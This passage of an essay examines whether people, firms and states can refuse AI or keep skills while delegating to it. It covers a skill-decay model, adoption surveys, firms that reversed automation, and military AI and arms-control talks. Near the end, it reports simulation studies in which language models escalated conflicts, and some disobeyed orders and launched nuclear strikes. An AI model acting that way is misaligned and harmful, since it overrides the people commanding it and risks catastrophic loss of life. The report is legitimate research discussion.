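
These studies last from an hour to a few years. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use a mathematical model to ask where repeated use of AI leads in the long run. Their model follows one person who faces many similar tasks, doing some herself and delegating the rest. It needs five quantities:

- θ is her skill, from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work.
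- p is the share of tasks she delegates.
- a is the AI's skill on the same scale.
- Δ is the strength of decay, or how quickly skill fades when she delegates.
- κ is how quickly she changes her habits in response to results.

Her skill changes at the rate

θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the square brackets is learning, which is greater when she does more tasks herself and when she still has a lot to learn. The second term is forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks she delegates and with how much skill she has to lose. The factor θ(1 − θ) in front keeps skill between 0 and 1.

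Her delegation changes at the rate

κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

Here (1 − θ)² measures how bad her own work is and (1 − a)² how bad the AI's work is. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does and less when it does worse. She considers only current results, not how delegation will affect her skill later.

If the share of tasks she delegates were fixed at p, then wherever her skill started, it would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where Δ is the decay strength. With Δ = 2, her skill would settle at about 0.82 if she delegated a tenth of her tasks and about 0.33 if she delegated half.

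When a person adjusts how much she delegates based on her results, there are two stable outcomes instead of one. She can end up with full skill and delegate nothing, or with no skill and delegate everything. A skilled person has little reason to delegate, so she keeps practising. Someone who delegates a lot falls further behind the AI, which gives her more reason to delegate.

#### The saddle point and the boundary

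Between the two outcomes lies a point where neither skill nor delegation changes. There, her skill must equal the AI's, so that she has no reason to change how much she delegates, and learning must exactly balance forgetting. This gives

θ = a and p = (1 − a) / (1 − (1 − Δ)a)

With an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, the point lies at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation share of 0.5/1.5, or one third. At a skill of 0.5, each task she delegates lowers her skill twice as much as each task she does herself raises it. Her skill therefore stays constant when she does two tasks for every one she delegates, so she delegates one third of them.

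Mathematicians call this a saddle point. A ball placed on a saddle could rest in the middle, but almost any nudge makes it roll off to one side. Suppose she starts at a skill of 0.5 and delegates 40 percent of her tasks. Forgetting then outweighs learning, her skill drops below the AI's, and she starts to delegate more, which makes her skill drop further. If she had started by delegating 30 percent, learning would have outweighed forgetting, her skill would have risen above the AI's, and she would have delegated less and less.

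A curve through the saddle point separates the starting levels of skill and delegation that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. The curve slopes upward, so people with less skill become dependent at lower levels of delegation. Beginners are therefore the most vulnerable, but even an expert will lose her skill if she starts out delegating enough.

#### Why better AI makes low skill more likely

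A better AI lowers this boundary. At an AI skill of 0.8 and the same decay strength, the saddle point lies at a skill of 0.8 and a delegation share of 11 percent. With the same starting skill of 0.5 and the same delegation share of 30 percent, the person is now above the boundary and will end up with no skill.

When the AI's skill was 0.5, she only had to improve a little to do better than it. Now she has to reach 0.8 before she has any reason to delegate less. Until then, the AI does better than she does, so she delegates more, practises less and never reaches 0.8. As the AI approaches perfection, the set of starting points from which she becomes highly skilled shrinks to almost nothing.

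Someone who starts below the AI's level also has less warning that using it will leave her worse off. Huang and Vishnoi prove that she may do better work with AI at first but will eventually do worse than if she had never used it. In their simulations, the early gain can last much longer when the AI is better, because someone learning without AI takes longer to catch up.

#### What the model leaves out

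Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe the kinds of outcome that are possible. They have not fitted it to data from real people, so it cannot be used to estimate how many programmers or doctors will lose their skills. They tried several variations, including AI that is better at some tasks than others and people who learn by studying the AI's answers. The two outcomes persisted, although people who learn from the AI keep some skill even when they delegate everything.

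The proof that AI users do worse in the long run relies on the model's assumption that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, and therefore overtakes any AI that is not. This assumption looks less and less realistic. If people can't reach the AI's level however long they practise, delegating everything gives the best results both now and later. People who delegate everything would still lose their skill, and with it the ability to do without the AI, but no decline in their work would alert them to the loss.

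The model also leaves out competitors who could undercut the person while she learns. She delegates because the AI's results look better to her. Adding competition would probably make low skill more likely. A junior translator who could surpass the AI after five years of practice needs clients in the meantime, and they may prefer a cheaper translator who delegates to AI.

### What it costs to keep a skill

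The simplest way to keep a skill is to continue doing some of the work yourself. How much practice this takes depends on how fast the skill fades. In Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation, a person who wants to stay at a skill of 0.8 can delegate only 11 percent of her tasks if the decay strength is 2, but 71 percent if it is 0.1. If we measured how quickly different skills decay, we would know much more about whether people can keep the option to refuse AI without doing much of the work themselves.

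Regular practice can cost a firm much less than refusing AI altogether. Suppose delegating a whole job saves the firm's rivals 10 percent of the price, spread evenly across the job's tasks. If the firm keeps a fifth of the tasks for its staff, it gives up a saving of 2 percent. With a profit margin of 8 percent and customers who won't pay extra for human work, it could afford that, but refusing AI completely would push it into a loss. The cost of practice grows as AI improves. Once rivals save 40 percent, keeping a fifth of the tasks uses up the firm's entire margin.

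When doctors practise without AI, their patients sometimes get worse care. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients out of every 100 when they had AI. If a hospital makes these doctors work without it so that they learn to spot polyps themselves, some of their patients will leave with polyps that the AI might have caught. Patients of experienced doctors seemed no worse off without AI. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to trainees first because they benefit most, but trainees also have the most left to learn.

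People can also keep learning while they use AI by making sure they understand the work, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did. This takes longer than full delegation. It also takes discipline, which a company can't assume its staff will have just because the software offers explanations. AccComp's accountants rarely looked at the explanations their program offered for seven years.

A company can instead pay a few people to maintain the skill. This costs less than training the whole staff, but AccComp relied on a single person and lost her when it needed her most. A useful reserve needs several people who regularly do the work themselves, enough to teach the others or take over if the machine stops, even though they will look like an unnecessary expense most of the time.

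Retraining puts off the time and expense of rebuilding a skill until someone needs it. At AccComp it worked, though slowly. The accountants studied tax law and the old program's manual, and used the program's past reports to work out how it had done the calculations. The company held workshops, made outside courses compulsory and had the staff write down what they learned. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. In the meantime, the manual work threatened to use up nearly all the profit on some of the company's services, and the team leader still thought automation was the better approach.

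AccComp could retrain because other people still knew how to do the work. The software company had consultants, and the chamber of commerce ran courses. An occupation that has trained no newcomers for thirty years may have nobody left who can teach it. Waiting also makes recovery slower for individuals. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, a person who stops delegating takes about three times as long to get back to a skill level of 0.5 when starting from 0.01 as when starting from 0.25. But the equations treat someone who has forgotten a skill like a beginner, and people may well relearn a skill faster than a beginner learns it.

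Keeping every skill would be wasteful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that drivers with automatic cars, for example, can safely lose the ability to change gears by hand. The skills most worth keeping are those people need to check the machine's work, take over when it fails, or stop using it if they change their minds. A company that maintains these skills has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and it may see no benefit for years. The newcomers it trains may also leave to work for the rival. Professional standards can remove this disadvantage if they require every competitor to keep its staff in practice. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues expect such outside pressure to help in hospitals, where society insists that staff remain competent.

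## How costly is it to refuse AI today?

A firm can afford to keep its staff practiced at working without AI as long as its rivals save little by using it. In late 2026 most firms still seem to be in that position. AI is spreading steadily, but most firms that have it use it to help their staff, and few report any effect on their revenue or headcount. Refusing can have worse consequences for workers whose employer insists on AI, and for people who need a service that no longer has a human to talk to.

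### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) averaged six successive surveys and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI, compared with 23.3 percent of firms with one to four.

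Older American figures look much lower because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services. When it widened the question to any business function in November 2025, the share rose from about 10 percent to about 18 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The share barely moved when the Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, because of an executive order, to ask about "Super Intelligence".

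Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the EU's statistics agency, Eurostat, publish similar figures for firms with at least ten staff. The Eurostat figures below come from The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

| Firms counted | Earlier share using AI | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| US, all employers | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (late October 2026) |
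| UK, 10 or more staff | about 12% (September 2023) | about 35% (June 2026) |
| EU, 10 or more staff | 13.5% (2024) | 20% (2025) |

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher figure, 69 percent, in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The ONS explains that executives tend to report any AI use anywhere in the firm, and that surveys with more large firms get higher figures. Surveys of individuals also give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, San Francisco Fed, 2026) put the share of Americans using generative AI for work at about 41 percent in late 2025, when about 18 percent of firms reported using AI.

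Whichever figure is right, most firms use AI lightly. Only 10 percent of the British firms that use AI told the ONS they use it extensively. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues spend an average of 1.5 hours a week using it.

### Why firms adopt it, and why others don't

If competition were forcing firms to adopt AI, many should give that as their reason. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey of 3,500 British businesses for the government's technology department, gives mixed evidence. Among firms that used AI or were planning or considering it, 65 percent wanted to be more efficient and only 12 percent mentioned competition. But in longer interviews, many adopters said their primary reason was to stay competitive, and one large company described AI as "imperative to survival".

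These adopters tended to believe that most businesses were already using AI and that their own would fall behind without it. Only 16 percent of the businesses in the survey used AI at the time of the interviews in early 2025, and even in information and communication, the sector with the highest rate, the figure was 43 percent. The adopters were wrong about how common AI was, but the fear of falling behind may still have been reasonable for a firm whose closest rivals used it.

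Most firms without AI have not refused it in any strict sense. In Britain, 81 percent of firms with no plans to adopt AI told DSIT that they had found no use for it. In the EU, 11.1 percent of all firms in 2025 had considered AI but did not use it, according to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. That is only about one in seven non-users. Cost is seldom the obstacle. According to the North Carolina Department of Commerce, 63 percent of the state's firms with no plans for AI told the Census Bureau that it didn't apply to their business, and 7 percent said it was too expensive.

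A smaller group has moral objections. In the DSIT survey, 22 percent of businesses said ethical concerns were holding them back or had done so, and four fifths of those, or roughly 18 percent of British businesses, called the concerns significant. How these firms fare would be the best evidence of how much refusing AI hurts a business, but the survey did not follow them over time.

### Have the firms without AI lost anything?

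Adopters report modest gains so far. Three quarters of AI-using firms told DSIT that their workforce had become more productive, but 77 percent had seen no change in revenue and 12 percent had seen an increase. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. Tabarrok reports that when the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7 percent reported no change, and the rest split almost equally between more jobs and fewer.

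Firms that use AI more widely tend to perform better. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found this among American businesses, using about 117,000 responses to the Census Bureau's extra questions on AI. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that higher adoption in European countries went with higher output per worker, especially where firms used AI for image recognition or to automate processes.

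Neither result shows that AI caused the difference. The ONS found that well-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI, and such firms would probably do better anyway. The French study of industrial robots measured what happens to a firm when its rivals adopt robots, but these two studies don't measure the equivalent for AI. A firm can gain from AI by doing things it couldn't do before, without taking customers from other firms.

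Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, which gives a rough idea of the pressure to come. If a firm refuses AI while its rivals all achieve that gain and pass the whole saving on to customers, prices fall by at most 1.4 percent, and a firm with a profit margin of 8 percent keeps most of its profit. But a few firms could gain ten times the average, and one of those could ruin a direct competitor.

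### Most firms use AI as an aid

Adoption figures are a poor measure of delegation because they count a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that lets AI approve loans. Two thirds of the AI-using firms that Bonney and colleagues studied used AI only to help people with their tasks. Among the firms where AI had replaced tasks, 71 percent had handed over only a small number.

The European Commission surveyed small and medium-sized firms about AI and "algorithmic management", software that helps managers schedule, monitor or assess staff. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 42 percent used such tools but only 2 percent fully automated decisions.

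British firms gave similar answers about checking. Of those using AI, 67 percent told DSIT that people checked its output significantly, and 2 percent said nobody checked it. Since 16 percent of firms used AI, only about one British firm in 300 used it without any checking.

That probably understates delegation. A firm that checks most of its AI output may still let some decisions through unread. Few firms had a set procedure for checking, and most left it to whoever had used the tool. The survey respondents were in charge of their firms' technology and may not have known how carefully colleagues read the AI's output. The answers also date from early 2025, when only 7 percent of AI-using firms had agents, systems that carry out whole tasks. Still, most firms that use AI today could apparently stop without rebuilding a decision process from scratch.

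### Workers whose employer insists

Many people use AI at work without being told to. In Britain, the ONS found that 55 percent of employees say they use it for work or education, far more than the share of firms that report using it. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also records workers using AI at firms that have not formally adopted it.

Some employers have made using AI compulsory. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff in a memo that he expected everyone to use AI and that performance reviews would ask about it. Before hiring someone, teams had to show why AI couldn't do the work. Lütke said employees were welcome to try opting out, but he did not see how that would work.

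Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in an August 2025 podcast interview that he had given his engineers until the end of the week to sign up for AI coding tools. He said he called a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't and fired the ones who had no good reason.

An engineer fired for refusing to use AI can look for an employer that doesn't require it, so how much she loses depends on how many such employers are left. Most American businesses report no use of AI, but many of them are shops, restaurants and building firms that hire few programmers. In the information sector, where programmers are more likely to find work, about half of firms use it.

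Both companies required people to use a tool, which is different from letting the tool decide. Shopify's hiring rule comes closer to delegation, because AI may do work that would have gone to a new employee. Such rules may hurt beginners most. *AI Hasn't Caused Mass Job Cuts Yet, But It Still Could* (Mousicos, 2026) suggests that graduates and entry-level workers are arguably suffering most from AI.

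The examples of two outspoken technology executives don't show how common such requirements are. The official surveys described here measure how many people use AI, but not how many would lose their jobs if they stopped.

### When nobody answers the phone

Customers can lose the human alternative to AI without being consulted. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its staffed helpline and directed people to a chatbot called Tessa. It took Tessa offline that May, after a user reported that the chatbot was giving dieting advice, but it did not reopen the helpline.

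The British tax authority, HMRC, tried something similar on a larger scale. In March 2024 it announced that its helpline for people filing their own tax returns would close from April to September every year, and that callers should use its online services, which include an automated assistant. Members of Parliament and accountants protested, and HMRC dropped the plan the next day.

Both organisations acted to save money or staff time, not because a competitor forced them to. The people who relied on them couldn't switch to another provider. A taxpayer who dislikes the chatbot, for example, can't file her return with another tax authority. The only way to keep the human service was therefore to complain to politicians.

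Businesses with rivals have more reason to keep human staff available to customers. Some British firms with large customer service operations told DSIT that they saw less value in AI because personal contact was a vital part of what they sold. That protects customers who can find such a firm and afford its prices. Other customers depend on a law or public protest to keep human service available, or on the AI performing badly.

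### Firms that changed their minds

Several firms that replaced people with AI got poor results. Ford, for example, installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems to replace veteran engineers. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a *Fortune* commentary, the board adviser Ryan McManus recounts how the systems disappointed and Ford rehired veterans, who helped train the machines and mentored younger staff. Ford has since returned to the top of a leading ranking of vehicle quality.

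There are other examples in customer service. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach one. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs in July 2025 because it expected a voice bot to take the calls. The staff union said calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and offered the workers their jobs back.

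These firms could go back because they did so early. The bank's staff had only just left, and Ford's engineers still knew how to inspect a car.

The reversals support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that companies notice when AI performs badly and take work away from it. But they are weak evidence of whether a firm could give up AI that performs well, because a company loses little by dropping a machine that does the job worse than its staff. The accounting firm that dropped its reliable depreciation software had a much harder time, even though it still had most of its accountants. Ford and Klarna also kept using AI, with more people alongside it.

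In The Irish Times' *‘Mania’ for adopting AI to cut costs poses long-term risks* (2026), Danny McCoy, who heads the Irish employers' group Ibec, asked firms whether they were simply replacing their dependency on employees with one on AI.

### The case that the pressure is weak

The evidence so far suggests that most firms can comfortably refuse AI. Three quarters of American businesses do not report using it, and most of the rest use it to help people who still do the work. The gains to firms that use AI are too small to threaten a rival with an ordinary profit margin. According to Constantin (2026, *Stanford AI100 report*), Stanford's AI100 study, a long-running review of the field, concluded in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way". Mousicos reports that several AI company leaders who had predicted mass job losses have also softened their forecasts.

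Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change to continue. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise their work around a new technology. Electric motors, for example, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

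They argue that quick uptake of AI tools doesn't refute this, because people can try a tool without changing how they work. By August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The essay also explains why people might stay in control once AI has spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as machines take over tasks, more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do, monitoring them and correcting them. If they are right, a firm that insists on human oversight won't be at a disadvantage, because its rivals will be paying for oversight too.

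In *The missing quadrant*, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that AI is improving quickly but see a widening gap between its performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If the gap persists, competitive pressure should reach programmers well before it reaches people whose work is hard to grade.

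However, Kapoor and colleagues do not want to preserve every obstacle that slows AI down. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want to ask whether testing can be made faster without losing its purpose, rather than just conclude, as many people would, that AI's effects will be slow. They value institutions as a source of stability but think these need serious reform, and they want society to become more resilient so that it can withstand harm from AI that other defences fail to prevent.

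This makes slow adoption a less dependable safeguard. Some of the obstacles that now give refusers time also keep useful products from the public, so there are good reasons to remove them. A hospital that can refuse AI because approval takes ten years will have less time if approval takes two.

### Does slow adoption only delay the pressure?

People who worry about competitive pressure can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that it describes an early stage. Most of the British non-adopters whom DSIT interviewed thought AI was inevitable in their industry. That belief proves little by itself, but firms have been good at predicting their own adoption. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of American firms planned to use AI within six months, and the share using it at the end of June roughly matched that figure, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Between December 2025 and May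 2026, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and by early October 24.6 percent were using it.

The share of American businesses using AI grew at about 8 percentage points a year between November 2025 and October 2026. At that pace, half would be using it by late 2029. This is only a rough guide, because new technologies rarely spread at a steady rate, but it would be much faster than the electric motor, which took 40 years.

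The average firm's experience may also understate the pressure on some firms that refuse AI. A refuser loses customers when its own rivals gain an advantage, and those rivals may be large. In the winter of 2025–26, the 18 percent of American firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Between 50 and 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it. A small accountancy practice could face strong pressure from firms like these even if most businesses in its town had no use for AI.

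The reply is weaker on delegation. A firm that uses AI to draft reports may keep checking them for decades, and rising adoption doesn't show that checking is declining. Widespread use would force firms to delegate only if their competitors could profit by dropping human checks. That could happen if AI makes so few errors that checking rarely catches one, or if customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work.

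Even if the pressure arrives, a ten-year delay is useful. Governments could use the time to write rules that bind all rivals at once, while many people can still do the work without AI. They could also waste it, since a firm under little pressure today has no urgent reason to ask for such rules or to keep training its staff.

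## Can a state refuse AI when its rivals adopt it?

When rival firms push each other into delegating decisions to AI, their government can pass a law that binds them all. No one can do this for rival governments, each worried that another will automate its army first. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and no police force can make them comply.

In some ways, a state can refuse AI more easily than a firm can. A firm that loses money for long enough closes, but a state that falls behind usually survives with less influence. It can raise taxes to cover the cost of refusing, and nobody inside its borders can undercut it. But a state gets less warning. A shop notices within weeks when a rival takes its customers, while an army may go thirty years without a major war and then learn in a few days that it has fallen too far behind. Governments therefore have to decide largely based on what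 they fear a rival could do.

### When competition decides for a state

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has tried to work out when a society with such fears still has a choice. He explained his theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

The theory responds to a dispute among scholars over whether people control technology. Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner had described technology as a force with a direction of its own. Later scholars closely studied how particular inventions came about, saw people arguing and making choices, and concluded that people were in charge. Dafoe thinks the answer depends largely on the scale of the study. An engineer or a ministry has plenty of freedom from day to day, but over centuries competition limits which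 ways of living can last.

Dafoe argues that many groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to gain wealth or military strength. The others eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. He says technology only opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". This can happen with few wars, because leaders try to foresee defeat and avoid it.

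The theory implies that competition will decide the outcome if the technology brings a real advantage, some group adopts it and can put pressure on the others, and enough time passes. A society has more room to choose if any of these conditions fails, for instance because it is hard to invade or the technology does little for its economy or army. Dafoe also thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which should leave states freer than before. But he notes that politicians can still win support for reforms by warning that an adversary is getting ahead.

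Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for 200 to 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until, by his account, the country lost the skill. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government modernised as fast as it could. The sea had protected Japan's choice until foreign navies became too strong.

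Dafoe looked for a case like this and says that most are less clear. Leaders who arm because they foresee a threat behave much like leaders who simply admire military greatness, so it is hard to show that competition was the cause. The Japanese case is also somewhat reassuring for people who want their government to hold back from AI, because Japan's refusal lasted two centuries, which would be long enough for most of them.

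### A test across two centuries

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) used data from many countries to test whether states adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among them.

One theory is that governments often resist new technology because established industries lobby against it, but a foreign threat gives leaders a reason to overrule the lobbyists. In a model of this theory, a government may get into a dispute with another state whose strength it can't choose. If strength varies widely between states, most disputes are so lopsided that the weaker side backs down, and a few more railways would rarely change which side that is. If states are closely matched, a small improvement is more likely to change the outcome.

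Their data cover twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year, they measured the growth in each technology's use per person. They stopped counting a technology once its leading user began to abandon it, so a country did not appear technologically backward because it sent fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived.

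To measure how concentrated power was, they used each state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If π is a state's share and n is the number of states, the formula is

concentration = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where Σπ² means the sum of the squared shares. The result is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. In an invented world of four states, where one has 70 percent of the power and the others have 10 percent each, it is 0.6. The real figure ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

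Milner and Solstad found that adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. At average concentration, use of a new technology grew 4.26 percent a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, a fairly ordinary change, the expected growth was 5.6 percent, or about 31 percent faster. The effect grew by about 20 percent when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are little use against a foreign rival. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

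Sweden's railways illustrate how competition between states can overcome resistance to a technology. Sweden's parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Supporters compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay for them. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on building them. However, Milner and Solstad's measure of how concentrated power was among states had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, so alarm at this war may explain the decision better than the general spread of power.

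The statistical evidence also has weaknesses. The main analysis uses 82,567 observations, but all countries share the same concentration figure in any given year, so there are fewer than 200 distinct values of concentration. Other worldwide changes over the same decades could explain part of the effect. When Milner and Solstad compared whole years and controlled for the world's average level of democracy, the estimate shrank by about a third. They also concede that a state's power is difficult to separate from its use of technology, although the result held when they left steel and energy out of their measure of power.

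The study measures how fast countries adopted technology, not what happened to those that refused. Its estimates imply that use still grew by about 2.9 percent a year when concentration was one standard deviation above average. Rivalry between states seems to speed up adoption that would mostly happen anyway. Local conditions also matter a great deal, because the main model, with all its variables, explains only about 9 percent of the variation between countries, technologies and years.

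### How quickly would a refusing state fall behind?

The technologies in that study were mostly civilian, and a state could likewise use AI widely without letting it make military decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which had many uses, rather than to a single weapon such as a missile. For example, an army might let AI sort drone footage but still have officers choose the targets.

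According to Horowitz, if military AI develops out of commercial products, it will spread quickly enough for a state that waits to catch up. If the important uses come from secret military research or need enormous computing power, early adopters will keep their lead and a state that waits will be at a greater disadvantage. In either case, much depends on how a military organises itself around the technology. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw the planes mainly as spotters for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

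In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that technologies with many uses affect military strength broadly but only after a delay, partly by making the whole economy more productive. This suggests that a state could refuse to delegate particular military decisions to AI for some years without becoming much weaker, especially if it keeps using AI in its economy. The delay offers less protection when survival depends on a few seconds.

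### Why faster weapons leave less time for people

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 60 seconds before it hits, and the ship needs 20 seconds to shoot it down. The captain has 40 seconds to decide. If the enemy builds missiles that fly twice as fast, the warning shrinks to 30 seconds and the captain has 10. If they fly three times as fast, the warning is 20 seconds and she has no time to decide. The ship has to fire without waiting for her, or the missile will hit it.

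Two rivals can end up handing a captain's decision to machines even if neither wants machines in charge. Each can build faster missiles because the other has better defences. As in the race between trading firms, a person may then be too slow to decide, even if her judgement is excellent.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) expect such incentives to push people out of many military roles. They apply the argument of Kulveit and colleagues to armed forces, where leaders value speed, efficiency and lethality. Once AI is faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, a commander who refuses it may look irresponsible. As AI takes over more of an operation, people also find the operation harder to follow, and so harder to oversee.

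Delegation to AI can start with advice. A US plan for linking the armed forces, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, has three stages: sense, make sense and act. AI belongs mainly in the second stage, where it sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The plan also aims to bring nuclear command and communications into the same system. The commander still decides, but if she has only eight seconds to consider the system's recommendation, she can do little more than approve it.

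A state can sometimes gain time in other ways. Better radar gives earlier warning. A nuclear-armed state that could still retaliate after a first strike has less need to launch within minutes, so it can keep people in charge of the decision to launch even if its rival does not.

### Why commanders may still want people in charge

Machines make mistakes, and in war these can be catastrophic. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to notify his superiors, who might have launched a counterattack. He decided it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellites' warning. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether an AI system controlling nuclear weapons could allow this kind of disobedience.

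One good guess doesn't prove that people are more reliable than machines. A tired or frightened officer could have believed the alarm, and a better satellite would not have raised it. But people and machines tend to make different mistakes, so a state that requires both to agree before it fires is less likely to start a war by accident.

A second worry is that AI might escalate a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play military or foreign-policy decision-makers in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally chose violent escalation or even a nuclear strike. In a 2025 study, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed orders and launched nuclear strikes. The models in both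 experiments are now well out of date, and none had real weapons. The results are a reason to test current systems carefully, but they aren't enough to predict how those systems would behave.

Commanders also need someone who can answer for what happened. If a soldier fires across a border by mistake, the government can investigate, explain, punish the soldier and promise that it won't happen again. The other side may not believe the explanation, but it can evaluate it. If a government can't explain why its AI fired, its apology is less convincing. The policy researcher Chris Meserole, whom Fujimoto and Benz cite, argues that it would be exceedingly difficult to calm a crisis if the other side mistook such an accident for an attack.

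Armies may continue to need large numbers of people. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that when technologically equal sides fight for survival, they escalate until only large numbers of people can decide the war, so the United States cannot count on winning with more machines and fewer humans. If so, governments would still depend partly on citizens who can refuse to fight. But an army that needs many soldiers can still let machines choose most of its targets.

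These concerns affect how hard it is for rivals to hold back together. If delegating mainly helps a state win battles, rivals face something like a prisoner's dilemma. If it mainly raises the risk of an accidental war, they are closer to an assurance game, in which each will hold back if it trusts the other to do so. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that states might even insist that their enemies keep people in charge, because a fully autonomous enemy force could be more dangerous than one under human command. Defence against fast missiles probably fits the prisoner's dilemma best, and nuclear launch decisions the assurance game.

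### What states agreed in Geneva

In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss weapons that can identify and attack targets with little or no human oversight. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries supported proposals for adopting legally binding rules quickly, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November, the countries pledged to develop new rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be binding.

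The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, Russian objections defeated a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted to negotiate one within a year. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, which a single country will also be able to block.

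*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws, who called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". The reluctant countries were those that already have the technology, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). One would expect this if they have more to lose by refusing the technology than countries with no such weapons to give up. The hundred or so willing states could sign a treaty among themselves, but it would not bind the military powers.

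### What Washington said after the Shenzhen talks

The same week, two of those powers seemed to agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi, who had met in Shenzhen, had agreed on this.

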